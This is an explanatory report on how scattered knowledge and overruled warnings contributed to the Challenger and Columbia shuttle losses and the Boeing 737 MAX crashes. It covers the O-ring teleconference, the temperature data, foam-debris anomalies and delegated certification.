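# Engineering disasters and fragmented understanding: Challenger, Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

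## What is fragmented understanding, and who built these vehicles?

Understanding is fragmented when several parties each hold part of the knowledge needed to see a danger and no one combines it. Fragmented understanding is a popular explanation for the loss of the American space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, though it may fit some of these losses better than others.

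Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right solid rocket motor after the joint's seals failed. Those seals included O-rings, rubber rings that close the gap between motor segments.

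Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven aboard died, as on Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report Volume I* (2003), traced the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Sixteen days later, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air came in through the hole and melted the wing's structure from inside.

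Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, respectively, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On both flights, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

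### Parts, interfaces and interaction hazards

In this report, a part is any piece of a system that one group can design and test by itself, such as a rocket booster, a block of software or a pilot training course. An interface is any point where one part, or one group's work, affects another. Engineers design some interfaces, like the bolts that hold a fuel tank to a spacecraft, but an interface can also exist without anyone having planned it.

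Suppose a house has a gas boiler that vents through a chimney, and the owner adds a powerful extractor fan in the kitchen. The boiler burns cleanly and the fan moves as much air as advertised. But when both are running with the windows shut, the fan may pull air down the chimney and bring carbon monoxide into the room. This is an interaction hazard, a danger that arises from how parts affect each other and that may be invisible to someone who examines each part alone. The interface between the boiler and the fan is the air in the house, which neither installer thought was his to check. Integration is the work of checking that the parts behave safely together. Here, someone could do that in about ten minutes by running the fan at full power with the windows closed and watching whether the chimney still draws.

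A cracked boiler can leak the same gas. In that case a single part has failed, and a good boiler inspector would find the crack without knowing that the fan exists.

Columbia is the clearest interaction hazard of the three. The tank did its job, in that the shuttle reached orbit and flew a nearly trouble-free mission, but a piece of the tank damaged the wing. The 737 MAX is a mixed case. The wrong sensor reading was an ordinary fault, but the danger came from how the software responded to it and how little time that left the crew. Challenger fits worst, because the Presidential Commission found that no other element of the shuttle contributed to the joint's failure. One could still argue that a joint is itself an interface, and that the cold that morning acted on the rubber.

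The kind of hazard doesn't determine whether people's knowledge of it is fragmented. Knowledge about one bad seal can be scattered across four offices, while a single engineer may fully understand a subtle interaction.

The shuttle depended heavily on correct analysis of how its parts would work together. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA tested the main engines, boosters, tank and winged orbiter separately on the ground and relied on analytical models to certify the assembled vehicle. Earlier American spacecraft had flown in space without a crew first, but the shuttle carried two astronauts on its first trip to orbit.

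### Four situations that look alike afterwards

After a disaster people tend to say that "the organization" failed to understand the danger. That sentence can describe at least four different situations, which the house with the boiler can illustrate:

1. Nobody had the knowledge. No one involved had any idea that a fan can reverse a chimney.
2. The pieces existed, but no one combined them. The boiler fitter knew that the chimney drew weakly, the fan installer knew how hard the fan pulled, and the two never spoke.
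3. Someone combined the pieces and went unheard. A tenant worked it out and wrote to the landlord, who did not open the letter, or opened it and was not persuaded.
4. Someone knew and went ahead anyway, or hid it. The landlord read the letter, believed it, and let the rooms.

Strictly, only the case of the two installers who never spoke to each other is fragmented understanding. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Ignorance calls for testing and research, while fragmented understanding calls for someone whose job is to put the pieces together. When a warning goes unheard, the problem is authority, and the person who sees the danger needs some way to stop the work. If people are concealing what they know, an agency would waste its money by setting up an integration office.

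Official accounts often don't separate these failures. In a single sentence on organizational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed barriers that blocked safety information, the stifling of professional disagreement, and a lack of integrated management across the program. The first and third suggest that knowledge was scattered, and the second that people objected and were overruled. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness from its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the regulator. These findings may all be true of different people, but they don't show which failure did the most damage.

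The role of fragmented understanding in the Challenger disaster depends on which group one considers. The Presidential Commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, or that engineers at the booster's manufacturer still opposed flying. The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have decided to launch had they known all the facts. The information never reached those officials, although the engineers had given a warning and lost the argument. The remaining question is whether the managers in between misjudged what they heard or held it back.

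The boundaries between the four situations are also sometimes unclear. A manager who hears only that some engineers raised a concern and then settled it has received the message without most of its content. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this loss structural secrecy when no one intends it. The only way to sort such cases is to ask what a named person knew and did on a particular date. Each of the three disasters should be tested this way against all four situations, and more than one may apply.

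### Who did what on the shuttle

The shuttle consisted of an orbiter with three main engines, an external fuel tank, and two solid rocket boosters. Together they had more than 2.5 million parts. NASA divided the work among its own centers and a set of contractors, several of which changed names or owners between the two accidents. The table follows the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 description of the program, with the earlier names added.

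| Organization | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| NASA Headquarters, Washington | Leadership of the whole program; chair of the final readiness review |
| Johnson Space Center, Houston | Shuttle Program Office, crew training, mission control |
| Marshall Space Flight Center, Alabama | Management of the contracts for the main engines, fuel tank and booster motors |
| Kennedy Space Center, Florida | Assembly, final checks and launch |
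| Morton Thiokol, Utah (later ATK Thiokol) | Manufacture of the booster motor segments |
| Lockheed Martin (earlier Martin Marietta) | Manufacture of the fuel tank, near New Orleans |
| Boeing (before 1996, Rockwell International) | Orbiter and main engines |
| United Space Alliance, Houston (from 1996) | Day-to-day operation of the shuttle, with more than 10,000 employees |

United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, did not yet exist when Challenger was lost.

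The foam that fatally damaged Columbia came off a tank whose contract Marshall managed. It hit panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), the heat-resistant material on the front edge of the wing. Johnson managed the support contract for those panels. Lockheed Martin held both contracts by 2003. It had acquired the original panel maker through mergers, but separate divisions did the two jobs, so belonging to the same company is little evidence that the tank and panel teams talked to each other.

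NASA also had two lines of authority, one running through the program and one through the centers. Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office was in Alabama but formally belonged to the Program Office in Houston. In January 1986, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, was supposed to report booster problems to Stanley Reinartz, who ran the Shuttle Projects Office there. Reinartz was supposed to report them to Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Johnson, and Aldrich to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at Headquarters. William Lucas, who directed Marshall, was not in that chain. He told the Presidential Commission that he had never reported to Aldrich.

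### How a Flight Readiness Review is meant to work

NASA used the Flight Readiness Review to turn all this separate work into one decision. As the Presidential Commission described it, the review moved up through four levels, from Level IV at the bottom to Level I at the top.

At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that its own element was fit to fly. The certificate went to a Level III project manager at Johnson or Marshall, and Marshall's director also heard a presentation. Kennedy ran a parallel review of the launch equipment. At Level II, the program manager at Johnson collected endorsements from every element, including the contractors' statements that design and performance were up to standard. The associate administrator for space flight chaired the Level I meeting about two weeks before launch. NASA's chief engineer, the program manager, the center directors, the project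 managers and senior contractor staff also took part.

A Mission Management Team was then responsible from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the shuttle after landing. It met a day before launch to close unfinished work and discuss the weather and any new problems. Senior officials encouraged people to report concerns that came up after the main review, and program rules required managers to pass critical problems up to Level II and then to Level I.

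By Columbia's time the main steps were much the same. Senior managers accepted any remaining risk by signing a Certificate of Flight Readiness, which they could sign with an exception. At Columbia's review on January 9, 2003, tests on one component, a ball strut tie rod assembly, were still running, so the managers recorded this as an exception and carried it forward to the meetings just before launch. Once the shuttle was in flight, engineers were to bring any analysis first to the Mission Evaluation Room, whose manager would present it to the Mission Management Team.

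This system has the advantage that the people who know a part best vouch for it first, but each level sees mainly what the level below thought worth reporting. Independent safety staff could in principle have investigated for themselves, but the Presidential Commission found that those at Johnson lacked the expertise they needed on Marshall's hardware, which limited what Level II could oversee.

### Who did what on the 737 MAX

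Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a new version of a model first certified by US authorities in 1967. Other firms supplied parts, including the CFM engines, and repair shops serviced components. One repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had worked on the faulty sensor in the Lion Air aircraft. Airlines bought the planes, maintained them and trained the crews. Pilots learned about the aircraft largely from Boeing's manuals.

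The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the design before American airlines could fly it, and it split the job among offices. The Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office dealt with whether the design met the regulations. An Aircraft Evaluation Group judged Boeing's assumptions about how the plane would be operated, including how a crew would respond to a fault. A Flight Standardization Board assessed Boeing's proposed pilot training. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes these duties. It is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that the FAA convened after the crashes.

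FAA procedure called for the Aircraft Evaluation Group to join early, while Boeing was still defining its requirements. The reviewers thought this made sense because certification test pilots and the pilots who evaluate airline operations may not know everything about each other's fields.

### How delegated certification is meant to work

US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private parties, and it has done so for decades. In 1978 it began to let airlines and repair stations develop and use data for major repairs without FAA approval of the data, according to the agency's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). That rule created the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company may carry out specified functions for the FAA in areas such as engineering, manufacturing and maintenance.

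The company sets up a separate unit of its own employees. It pays their salaries, but they answer to the FAA for delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization*. For each requirement, the FAA decides whether to make the judgment itself or delegate it to the unit. The unit examines the evidence for the requirements delegated to it and sends the FAA a package of data. The FAA reviews that work and issues the type certificate, the approval of the design itself, only if it agrees.

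Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, largely because manufacturers employ far more specialists than any regulator can. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety, provided the regulator stays engaged. Staying engaged is demanding, since the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office had to make the judgments the FAA had not delegated and also supervise Boeing's unit. The FAA evidently still thinks the arrangement is workable, as it renewed Boeing's authority for three years in 2025 after seeing improvement in most of the areas it had monitored (Aviacionaldia, 2025).

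Delegation mostly divides up a list of regulations, and an engineer who signs for one of them vouches that the design meets that rule. These signatures don't establish that the rules together cover every way the parts can affect each other. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, warned in his covering letter that complex systems may interact in unforeseen ways, so an aircraft can comply with every applicable regulation and still not be safe.

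## Why did warnings about Challenger's seals not stop the launch?

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, because they expected the cold to make the O-rings in the booster joints seal more slowly. About two hours later their managers reversed the advice. The engineers were right about the cold but couldn't prove it that night, partly because of how the joint worked.

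### How the joint sealed, and why cold mattered

Workers at Kennedy stacked each booster motor from four steel segments, connected by what engineers called field joints. In each joint, a tongue on the upper segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped channel on the lower segment (the clevis), and two O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, sealed the gap between them. Putty separated the O-rings from the burning propellant.

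The joint had to seal itself in the first moments after ignition. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the sequence:

1. Hot gas pushes on the putty, which acts like a piston and compresses the air between it and the O-rings.
2. The air forces the first O-ring, the primary, into the gap and blocks it.
3. Meanwhile the rising pressure bends the joint, and the gap widens by up to 0.029 inches at the primary O-ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary.
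4. The primary has to stay pressed against the metal as the metal moves away. The gap opens fastest at 200 to 300 milliseconds and stops widening at about 600.

Ideally the O-ring seats within 100 to 200 milliseconds, before the gap has opened far. Cold makes this harder because compressed rubber springs back only about a fifth as fast at 30°F as at 75°F. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then drew the plates apart at about the speed at which the joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Since the real gap opens in 0.6 seconds, springiness alone could not have kept the joint closed even on a mild day, so the seal depended on gas pressure arriving in time to push the O-ring into place.

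That pressure works best when it can get behind the O-ring, which requires a little free space in the groove. Challenger's segments had grown slightly through earlier use. The gap in the joint that failed probably averaged only 0.004 inches, so the O-ring filled its groove. At about 28°F, the estimated temperature of the coldest part of the joint, it would have stayed squashed. When investigators tested this on a small rig, O-rings with a 0.004-inch gap did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently without leaking only from 55°F. With a 0.020-inch gap, they mostly sealed even at 25°F. The putty could also hold the gas back for half a second or more.

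NASA intended the secondary O-ring as a backup, but much of what could make the primary fail could also make the secondary fail. Bending in the joint opened the gap at both O-rings, and cold stiffened them both. Challenger had also stood through about seven inches of rain, and water freezing in the joint could lift the secondary off its seat. If each O-ring failed once in 100 launches for unrelated reasons, both would fail together once in 10,000 launches. But if one cold morning can disable both, the rate may be much closer to one in 100.

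The secondary seal also became less reliable as a backup within a fraction of a second after ignition. In August 1985, Thiokol's Brian Russell told NASA's Marshall center that the secondary would seal during the first 170 milliseconds, become less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and be unlikely to seal after that. If cold made the primary seal slow to seat, it might therefore fail too late for the secondary to help. This was the engineers' main argument on January 27.

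### What Thiokol and Marshall learned by 1983

In 1977 Thiokol's engineers used water to pressurize a motor case to one and a half times the normal pressure. Thiokol had expected the pressure to close the joint, but the tang and clevis bent apart by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol reported this to Marshall but did not think it would cause significant problems.

Engineers at Marshall disagreed almost at once. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which the branch chief John Miller signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A copy of the second went to George Hardy, who ran the booster project at the time. The Presidential Commission found no reply to Miller, and apparently neither memo reached Thiokol, the company that could have redesigned the joint.

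NASA graded parts by what would happen if they failed. The failure of a Criticality 1 part could by itself cause the loss of the vehicle or a life. Grade 1R meant the part had a backup. NASA graded the joint 1R in 1980, but acknowledged in the same entry that no one could verify the backup would work once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall's management stopped counting on the backup and removed the R on December 17, 1982. The joint now broke NASA's rule that a system must survive one failure, so it needed a waiver.

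The program office in Houston (Level II) and Headquarters (Level I) both approved this waiver in March 1983, a few days before the next flight. But Glynn Lunney, then the program manager in Houston, believed the backup seal would still work unless a joint's dimensions combined unfavorably. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at Headquarters, considered the booster one of the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Managers at Marshall largely shared Lunney's view, and some Marshall and Thiokol documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

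By January 1986 Arnold Aldrich had Lunney's job. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told investigators that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup. The astronauts seem not to have known about the problem either. John Young, who headed their office, wrote after the accident of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about."

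### How the warnings shrank on the way up

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, yet nobody reported the damage at the next Level I review. After more erosion in February 1984, Marshall reported the problem to Level I but also gave a reason to keep flying. Thiokol had calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and an O-ring had sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing.

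Officials later spoke of a "safety factor of three", because the deepest erosion was a third of the depth needed to make an O-ring fail in a test. The physicist Richard Feynman considered this a misuse of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. If engineers design a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and the load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Feynman also noted that some of the measurements behind the erosion formula were twice the values on the fitted curve, so erosion at twice the prediction would not have been surprising. In April 1985 an O-ring in a different joint, at the motor's nozzle, never sealed and lost 0.171 inches. The calculation had assumed that the O-ring would seal.

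Thiokol and Marshall had meanwhile made matters worse with a safety check. After assembly, workers blew air between the two O-rings to test for leaks. Putty could hide a leak, so Thiokol and Marshall raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast left holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas could jet through them onto the O-ring. Field joints showed damage on 14 percent of flights at the lowest pressure and 56 percent at the highest. Russell at Thiokol and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, both testified that they knew of this interaction hazard, but they kept the higher pressure because it showed that the O-ring could seal.

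Cold became a concern after a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Soot got past the primary O-ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall the next month that low temperature had made such leaks more likely. Mulloy had asked for a full history of the erosion, and he took an 18-page analysis that included temperature to the review at Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office. At the Level I meeting on February 21, the analysis was reduced to one page that did not mention temperature. It listed the risk as acceptable, partly because of the backup seal that NASA had officially stopped relying on two years earlier.

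In July 1985, after the nozzle O-ring failed, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, meaning that someone had to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before each launch. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Diane Vaughan, who examined what looked like the worst rule violations in the case and reported that they had complied with NASA's rules. That may well be true of the waivers, but the silence about them is harder to excuse, because NASA required projects to report launch constraints to Level II, and the Presidential Commission found no mention of this one in any readiness review.

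The constraint also disappeared from Marshall's tracking system. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems, although nobody had solved them. When the commissioners asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but on January 23, five days before the launch, someone marked the problem closed by mistake. Marshall's quality staff therefore did not raise it at Challenger's review. A correct entry might not have changed much, because the constraint covered the nozzle joint, not the field joint that failed.

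On August 19, 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed Headquarters on the history of the erosion and said that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical". They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and their conclusions included no warning about cold weather. The commissioners thought that Headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before the next flight. Aldrich complained that this briefing and related reviews had bypassed his office in Houston.

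People inside Thiokol used much stronger language. On July 31 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Lund set up a task force. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager on the motor project, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. He came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted that he had not told "the right people".

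### The teleconference of January 27

The discussion that night began with a question from Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project at NASA's Marshall center. At about 1 p.m., after wind had forced a postponement, he asked a Thiokol representative whether the company was worried about the cold forecast for the next morning. By late afternoon Ebeling had called Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald asked the engineers in Utah to recommend a launch temperature and insisted that this be an engineering decision.

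After a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Reinartz told the Presidential Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

The main call started at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people at three sites: 14 in Utah, 15 at Marshall and 5 at Kennedy. They had no video link, so they followed charts that Thiokol had sent by fax, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would take longer to seal, and in testimony he compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. When someone asked for numbers, he had only those on the charts, though he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get more data since October. Someone also pointed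 out that soot had passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on the 53°F flight was blacker and covered more of the joint. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been in flight.

Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He recalled arguing that such a limit might prevent them from launching until April. NASA had already accepted flying with one effective seal, and he saw nothing in the data to suggest it would fail. An O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test device, not a real joint. Hardy, by now deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran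 Thiokol's booster programs, at first supported the engineers, then asked for five minutes off the line.

The private discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each gave up when he saw he was not persuading them. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that, if it failed to seal, the secondary would seal the joint. Thiokol's own figures from August gave little support to the second argument if the primary was slow to seal.

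Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night he had to try to prove that the motor would not work, and he couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The reversal probably decided the outcome, because there had been only one flight at 53°F and none colder, so neither side could prove its case. The commissioners concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that the pressure had made much difference to him.

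Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. Reinartz invited comments, nobody objected, and the call ended at about 11:15. McDonald, who was in the room with Reinartz and Mulloy at Kennedy, had argued for a delay during the break and again afterwards. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the range for which Thiokol had qualified the motor. The people listening at Marshall did not hear his objections.

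Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich shortly afterwards about the ships that recovered the boosters and about ice on the launch pad, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring issue resolved and a matter for his own level. At about 5 a.m. Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it, but he did not tell Aldrich or Jesse Moore at Headquarters. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy's director Richard Smith were not on the call with Thiokol, and all four testified that they had not known of its objections. No astronaut was on that call either.

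### What the temperature records could have shown

The 75°F flight was awkward for the engineers because it seemed to show that seals leaked in warm weather too. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage. The middle column of this table shows that comparison, and the last column adds the flights without damage. The table covers field joints on the 23 flights before the accident whose boosters NASA recovered.

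| Joint temperature at launch | Damaged field joints | Flights with no field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 2 on one flight | 0 |
| 57°F | 1 | 0 |
| 58°F | 1 | 0 |
| 63°F | 1 | 0 |
| 70°F | 1 on each of two flights | 2 |
| 75°F | 2 on one flight | 1 |
| Other temperatures from 66°F to 81°F | 0 | 13 |

The coldest flight looks no worse than the warmest in the middle column. The last column, however, shows that all 16 undamaged flights were at 66°F or above. Damage occurred on all four flights below that temperature and on only three of the 19 others.

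Chance is unlikely to explain why the four coldest flights all had damage. If temperature had no effect, the seven damaged flights would be a random draw from the 23. Of the 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23, only 35 include only damaged flights, so the chance that the four coldest would all have damage is about 1 in 250. This overstates the case a little, because anyone who picks four as the cutoff has already seen the data. The calculation takes only a few minutes by hand, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had done an analysis of this kind.

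The danger of launching at 31°F was harder to estimate, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature: ln(p/(1−p)) = a + bT, where p is the chance of damage and T the temperature. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F. Teaching notes from the University of Waterloo use their article to show what can go wrong when people judge a trend from part of the data.

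The 13 percent depends on some strong assumptions. The straight line has to hold 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, and the binomial model assumes that a shuttle's six field joints fail independently, which would put the risk for each at about 2.3 percent. Estimating the risk of losing the shuttle from the risk of O-ring damage also requires knowing how often the secondary O-ring would fail, and heat had reached the secondary in only one field joint. If the estimate is roughly right, Challenger was likely to survive the launch, and its managers would then have had another success to cite.

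Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, partly blamed the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that they had the evidence to stop the launch but never plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They wrote that Tufte's own graph plotted the wrong kind of damage, used temperatures that the engineers did not have that night, and mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures. Boisjoly's testimony supports the first point, since he was worried about gas getting past a slow seal and much less about how deeply it eroded the rubber. But a list of undamaged warm flights would have been the obvious answer to the 75°F objection, if anyone could have assembled it in time.

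NASA's managers thought the risk was much lower than many working engineers did. Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Solid rockets of all kinds had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that even with special care 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the shuttle's main engines, with those at the manufacturer estimating 1 in 10,000 and those at Marshall 1 in 300.

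### Which failure occurred at which level?

Journalists and academics have mostly followed the Commission in blaming bad communication, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall. This explanation fits the officials at the top of the hierarchy better than the managers in the middle.

Thiokol's engineers had put together enough information to give the right advice. Their managers, and Mulloy and Reinartz at Marshall, heard that advice at length but were not persuaded, so the failure at this level was that they did not heed a warning. Whether any of them knew the danger and launched anyway is a separate question. Neither Thiokol nor NASA fully understood how the joint sealed, so some ignorance was also involved.

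Hardy and the others listening at Marshall heard the original recommendation, but after the break they heard only Kilminster, and could reasonably have thought that the engineers had changed their minds. Hardy testified that he would not have recommended launching if he had known they still objected.

The warning never reached Aldrich and Moore. The engineers in Utah had already put the evidence together, but managers below Aldrich stopped their warning from going further, so from Houston or Washington this may look like fragmented understanding. It is less certain than the Presidential Commission supposed that Aldrich would have acted on the warning. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told him that it could not assure a safe flight with so much ice on the pad. Aldrich consulted NASA's own engineers, who expected no serious damage, and went ahead. The ice played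 no part in the accident, but the Commission criticized NASA for appearing to demand proof that launching was unsafe. Thomas, however, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known what Thiokol's engineers knew.

The crew had neither the warning nor the knowledge to reach it themselves.

The best example of fragmented understanding in the strict sense involves the team checking the pad for ice, who were not on the call. Between 7 and 9 a.m. they measured the boosters with an infrared thermometer and got about 25°F on the left one and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, the end where the joint failed. The 8°F reading may have been too low, since investigators later put the coldest part of that joint at 28°F. The team did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperatures, and the engineers who had spent the previous evening arguing about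 how cold would affect the rubber seals never saw it.

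## Why did NASA not find out that Columbia's wing was broken?

The engineers who worried about Columbia had two weeks to make their case, far longer than the one evening Thiokol's engineers had to argue that Challenger was unsafe. The morning after launch, photo analysts saw on film that debris had hit the left wing. Engineers and their managers made three separate requests for a picture of the wing in orbit, and the US military had begun to arrange one when NASA called it off. The main reason was that the managers in charge did not believe foam could seriously damage a shuttle. They had never tested a piece that large, but many shuttles had lost foam and landed safely.

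### Two requirements that depended on each other

The external tank held liquid oxygen at -297°F and liquid hydrogen at -423°F. Ice would have formed on the bare metal and broken off at launch, so workers covered the tank with an inch or two of foam. They shaped thicker foam ramps by hand over the bipod, the forward fitting that connected the tank to the orbiter. The foam could also come loose.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) explains that NASA had written requirements for both the tank and the orbiter. The tank's critical zone was to shed no debris during ascent, except for the normal wearing away of its surface by heat. The orbiter's heat shield, made up of tiles and RCC panels, had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a quarter dropped from six inches. Such a low figure made sense only if the tank met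 its requirement.

The energy of the foam that hit Columbia depended on its size, density and speed. The board's best estimate of its volume was about 1,200 cubic inches. During the flight, engineers estimated its speed at about 750 feet per second.

- Weight: 1,200 cubic inches is 0.69 cubic feet, which at 2.4 pounds per cubic foot weighs about 1.67 pounds.
- Mass: 1.67 ÷ 32.2 = 0.052 slugs, the unit of mass that goes with feet and pounds.
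- Energy: ½ × 0.052 × 750² ≈ 14,600 foot-pounds.

The foam had about as much energy as a 3,000-pound car has after falling five feet, some 2.4 million times the figure in the requirement. It struck the wing at a shallow angle, so much of its motion was along it, but at 20 degrees the motion into the surface still accounts for about 1,700 foot-pounds.

The comparison doesn't prove that the wing had to break. The heat shield was much tougher than required, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. But NASA had not tested how much of an impact the shield could withstand from a piece of this size.

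NASA knew from the start that the tank did not meet its requirement. On the first shuttle flight, in April 1981, Columbia lost 16 tiles and another 148 were damaged, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003). Engineers said afterwards that if they had expected so much debris, they would have found it hard to clear Columbia for launch. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for some 40 percent of that risk. Over 113 flights, the risk from debris would add up to between 4 and 5 percent. NASA praised the study but, in the board's view, never made full use of it. The study covered only the tiles, not the RCC panels.

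### How a hazard became a maintenance problem

If something went wrong on a flight, NASA could record it as an In-Flight Anomaly. A named part of the organization then had to fix the problem, or show that it was no threat, before the next launch. Managers often closed an anomaly with one of two labels. "Accepted risk" meant NASA understood a threat, could not eliminate it and chose to tolerate it. "Not a safety-of-flight issue" meant the problem did not threaten the crew or vehicle.

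In June 1983, during shuttle mission STS-7, a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp. Managers of the orbiter project reported the anomaly closed because workers had repaired the damaged tiles. The readiness papers for the next flight did not mention any fix to the foam that had caused the damage.

A 26-by-10-inch piece came off the same ramp in June 1992, on STS-50, and the orbiter returned with the largest area of tile damage yet. The tank project at Marshall and the Integration Office at Johnson each opened an anomaly. The Integration Office, which was supposed to look at how the shuttle's elements affected each other, called the damage an accepted risk and discussed it in Integration Hazard Report 37. The tank project decided that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Either conclusion was enough to let the next shuttle fly, so nobody had to resolve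 the contradiction between them.

Other flights had suffered more alarming damage. In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap left 707 dents in Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The commander, Robert Gibson, told the investigators that heat might have burned through the orbiter if the missing tile had not covered a thick aluminum plate. In March 1992, Atlantis came back with two gouges in an RCC panel, the larger almost two inches long. NASA closed that anomaly as unexplained but considered orbital debris the most likely cause.

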